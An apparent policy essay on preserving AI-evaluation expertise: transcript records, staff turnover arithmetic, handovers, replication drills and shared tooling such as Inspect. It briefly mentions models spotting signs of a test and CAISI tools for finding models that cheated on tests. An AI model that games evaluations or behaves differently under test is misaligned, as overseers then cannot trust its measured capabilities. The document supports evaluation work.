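Full transcripts are more useful than scores because a later team can use them to answer new questions. If evaluators discovered in 2027 that models recognise a certain kind of fictional company as a sign of a test, they could search transcripts from 2025 to see whether earlier models had noticed it too. Inspect also lets them apply a new scorer to an old log without running the model again.

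*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools as well as real failures by the model. A score alone can hide these differences. Many transcripts were equivalent to dozens of pages. If they averaged 30 pages, a person reading at two minutes per page would need nearly four working years to read them all. AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free program for analysing transcripts.

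Evaluators have to write down their reasoning, because transcripts do not record it. A note could be as short as this: "We raised the limit from 30 messages to 100 because nine of the 20 attempts stopped while still making progress. Raising it to 300 made no difference." A successor who reads it will not spend a week retesting those limits, and will know what to check when a new model works more slowly.

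Notes on failed attempts need a date and the name of the model, since a method that failed on one model may work on the next. Getting people to write these notes is harder. An evaluator with a report due gains nothing personally from explaining an abandoned idea to someone who will join years later. A manager could refuse to sign off an evaluation until the notes are done, though people may then write only the minimum.

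### Twenty-four specialists on two-year terms

Researchers who study staff turnover increasingly look at who leaves and when, as well as how many. *All Turnover Is Not Created Equal* lists losing workers all at once, losing skilled people and losing people in core jobs among the more damaging forms of turnover. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* proposes five things to examine, including how departures are spread over time and how skilled the remaining staff and the newcomers are. Losing a group of senior evaluators because their terms end together could be harmful on most of these counts.

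Suppose an evaluation body has 24 specialists who each serve a full 24-month term. If it hires them all in January 2027, they all leave in January 2029, and 24 newcomers start with nobody to learn from. If it hires one a month instead, after two years one person leaves and one arrives every month, and average experience stays at about 12 months.

Hiring everybody together does not reduce average experience in the long run. Staff experience climbs from zero to 24 months and then drops back, so it also averages 12 months over a full cycle. The problem is that a developer might release a dangerous model in the months just after the drop, when the staff have little experience.

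Now suppose that six of the 24 posts are permanent and that the same people have held them for four years, giving each 48 months' experience. If the other 18 staff are on staggered terms and average 12 months, the average for the whole team is (6 × 48 + 18 × 12) ÷ 24 = 21 months.

| Arrangement | Average experience | Most people leaving in one month | Experience left after they go |
|---|---|---|---|
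| All 24 hired together | 24 months, then 0 | 24 | 0% |
| One hired a month | About 12 months throughout | 1 | 92% |
| Six permanent, 18 hired together, after four years | 30 months, then 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Six permanent, 18 on staggered terms, after four years | About 21 months | 1 | 95% |

The permanent core helps most when the rest of the hiring has gone wrong. In the third row, 18 people leave at once, but each of the six who remain has to train only three newcomers. Permanent staff also leave, and if one in ten did so each year, which is within the usual range for British government digital staff, the average in the last row would be about 19 months.

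A core of long-serving staff also has drawbacks. After a decade, much of their knowledge may be about models that no longer exist, and the best of them may have become managers who no longer test anything. A core may also be hard to recruit, although the civil service's digital profession offers a ready-made career structure. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, so a core in the same proportion would need at least 25 people.

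An institute that has to grow quickly cannot hire one person a month. AISI reported its fifteen listed senior appointments to the Civil Service Commission in clusters, including four on 4 July 2025 and six on 24 October. The appointees may have started on different dates, but if they started together, AISI could spread out their departures by extending some terms by six months and others by a year, with the Commission's approval. It would have to offer the extensions early, because specialists who expect to leave in 2027 will start looking for other jobs well before then.

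### Pairs, handovers and people who come back

Staggered terms help only if experienced people teach the others. The simplest way is to have two people work on each evaluation, at least when they choose what to try next and read the transcripts. Collins found that copying a gas laser required contact with people who had already built one, and an evaluator's judgement probably spreads in much the same way.

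How an evaluation body pairs its staff affects how much knowledge it loses when they leave. In the staggered team of 24, half the staff leave within any year. If the body paired people at random, about 24% of pairs would lose both members within a year, and their shared knowledge could go with them. If it instead paired people whose terms end 12 months apart, each person who left would have a partner with a year to train somebody new.

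Having a successor start before the current postholder leaves protects knowledge that only one person has. In the staggered team, a one-month overlap for every post means paying 25 people instead of 24, or about 4% more. A three-month overlap costs 12.5% more. This is modest for a body that depends on a few specialists, but a government that limits headcount may not allow two people in one post.

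The evidence on advance notice is encouraging, but it again comes from shops. Kuhn and Yu, in *How Costly is Turnover?*, studied daily sales in small retail teams whose members had to give notice before leaving. A 10% increase in turnover cost the employer only about as much as a 0.6% pay rise. The researchers attribute this to personnel policies that kept three-quarters of departures from leaving a team short-staffed. They also found that morale fell once a colleague's departure was announced, so a notice period has a drawback.

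Evaluators are harder to replace than sales staff, but an employer that uses fixed-term appointments has much longer to prepare. It knows from the first day when each person is due to leave, so it can start looking for a successor six months ahead. This doesn't help if a government dismisses a whole team without warning, as the US government did with the USDS staff who worked on disease-tracking software.

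A body can also pay former staff to answer questions. If a former specialist is paid £500 a day, the rate for a salary of £110,000 over 220 working days, ten days a year would cost £5,000. Former evaluators are most useful for explaining why an old test works the way it does. They will be less help with new models if they have stopped testing, and those who still test may well work for a company whose models the body evaluates.

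Secondments, which lend an employee to another organisation for a fixed time, help a body stay in touch with people after they leave. None of the fifteen AISI appointments was a secondment, but the same list shows that Britain's competition regulator borrowed twelve lawyers from private firms for five to eight months each. AISI could borrow researchers from universities in the same way, and they could practise and teach their new skills when they returned. Secondees from AI developers would bring more relevant experience, but they would go back knowing how the government tests their employers' models.

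### Can a new team repeat an old test?

People who write instructions are poor judges of whether the instructions are complete, because they already know what is missing. A replication drill checks this by having a new team repeat an old evaluation without its authors. It could work like this:

1. A manager chooses a finished evaluation and hides the results from the new team.
2. The team gets the code, settings and notes, but may not speak to the authors. Inspect can export the settings of an old run to a file that starts a new one.
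3. The team runs the test on the same model and writes down what it thinks the result means.
4. The authors compare the two evaluations and look for anything the team had to guess.
5. Somebody adds the missing information to the notes.

The drill has to happen before the authors leave, or nobody can do the fourth step properly. It also needs a model that is still available. Developers withdraw old models, so an open-weight model, which the body can download and keep, is a safer choice.

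A repeated test doesn't have to match the original score exactly. Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 problems in the original test, with one attempt at each. Even a perfect repeat could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. A score of 32 would therefore be little evidence of a problem with the notes, but a score of 15 would suggest that they had left out something important.

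Reproducing a score mainly tests the records. To test the team's judgement, the manager could secretly break one of the tools, for instance by making it cut off long results, and see whether the newcomers notice the fault before they report that the model cannot do the task.

No evaluation body seems to have published the results of such a drill. The closest thing is a pilot exercise in which several national institutes tested the same model. The first lesson the International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew was that small differences in method can greatly affect results. According to NIST, the institutes documented what they did so that they could compare approaches, and used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. They also helped each other debug the code. A team whose predecessors have left would not have that help, so it could expect at least as much trouble.

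### Keeping the skill somewhere else

If an evaluation body closes or loses a whole team, its knowledge may survive in other organisations. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research use the same software, Inspect, and test similar models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes also use Inspect. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it reached an agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 on evaluation practice and sharing findings.

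The British and American bodies also have some of the same skills. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its work on tools that use AI to find cases where a model cheated on a test, and CAISI included the lessons in a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators. If either body lost its specialists in this area, it could ask the other for help, provided their governments were still cooperating.

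Backups of this kind work only if the other organisation keeps running evaluations. Universities have permanent researchers and a steady supply of students, but developers rarely give them new models before release. Independent evaluators may get earlier access, but they rely on developers' goodwill, as AISI does, and recruit from the same small pool. A successful independent evaluator might therefore preserve AISI's methods but also hire away its staff.

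Sharing one tool also has a drawback. If every evaluator uses Inspect, a mistake in Inspect can affect all their results in the same way, and comparing those results will not reveal it. Having at least one partner repeat important tests with different software would be worth the extra cost.

Some knowledge cannot go to outsiders. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. A university can keep the general skill of testing an AI agent, but probably not the details of a test for whether an AI would help someone build biological weapons. Other parts of the British government or a trusted ally are the most likely backups for those details.

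### Secret records, old tests and AI assistants

Secrecy also limits who can use a body's records. A newcomer waiting for security clearance cannot read the most sensitive transcripts, and the person who could have explained them may leave in the meantime. Evaluators can reduce this problem by storing dangerous details separately. For example, a note that a tool cut off long results can go in a record open to all staff, while the model's answers about a pathogen stay in a restricted one.

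Even a complete record becomes less useful as models change. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that letting agents use more computing power during a test changed their measured capability, and even how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A team that repeated a 2024 test with the old limit on computing power could underestimate a new model. If the notes record that the limit was set to save money, the team will know it can raise the limit. AISI calls its playbook a "snapshot" and promises to keep updating it, which will take staff time every year.

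AI assistants make large records much easier to use. An add-on for Inspect helps AI coding agents read its logs and analyse the results, so a newcomer could ask which past tests failed because of a broken tool and get an answer in minutes. Assistants can also suggest what to try next. A body with good assistants may depend less on the memory of its longest-serving staff.

But if information is missing from the records, an assistant that searches them won't have it either. If nobody wrote down why a team abandoned a method, the assistant can only infer the reason, and a newcomer may mistake a plausible guess for a documented fact. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that produced errors, so an assistant could not recover the rest later.

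A body could use assistants to find these gaps while the people who can fill them are still available. For example, an assistant could list the unexplained settings in each finished evaluation and send questions about them to the people who chose them.
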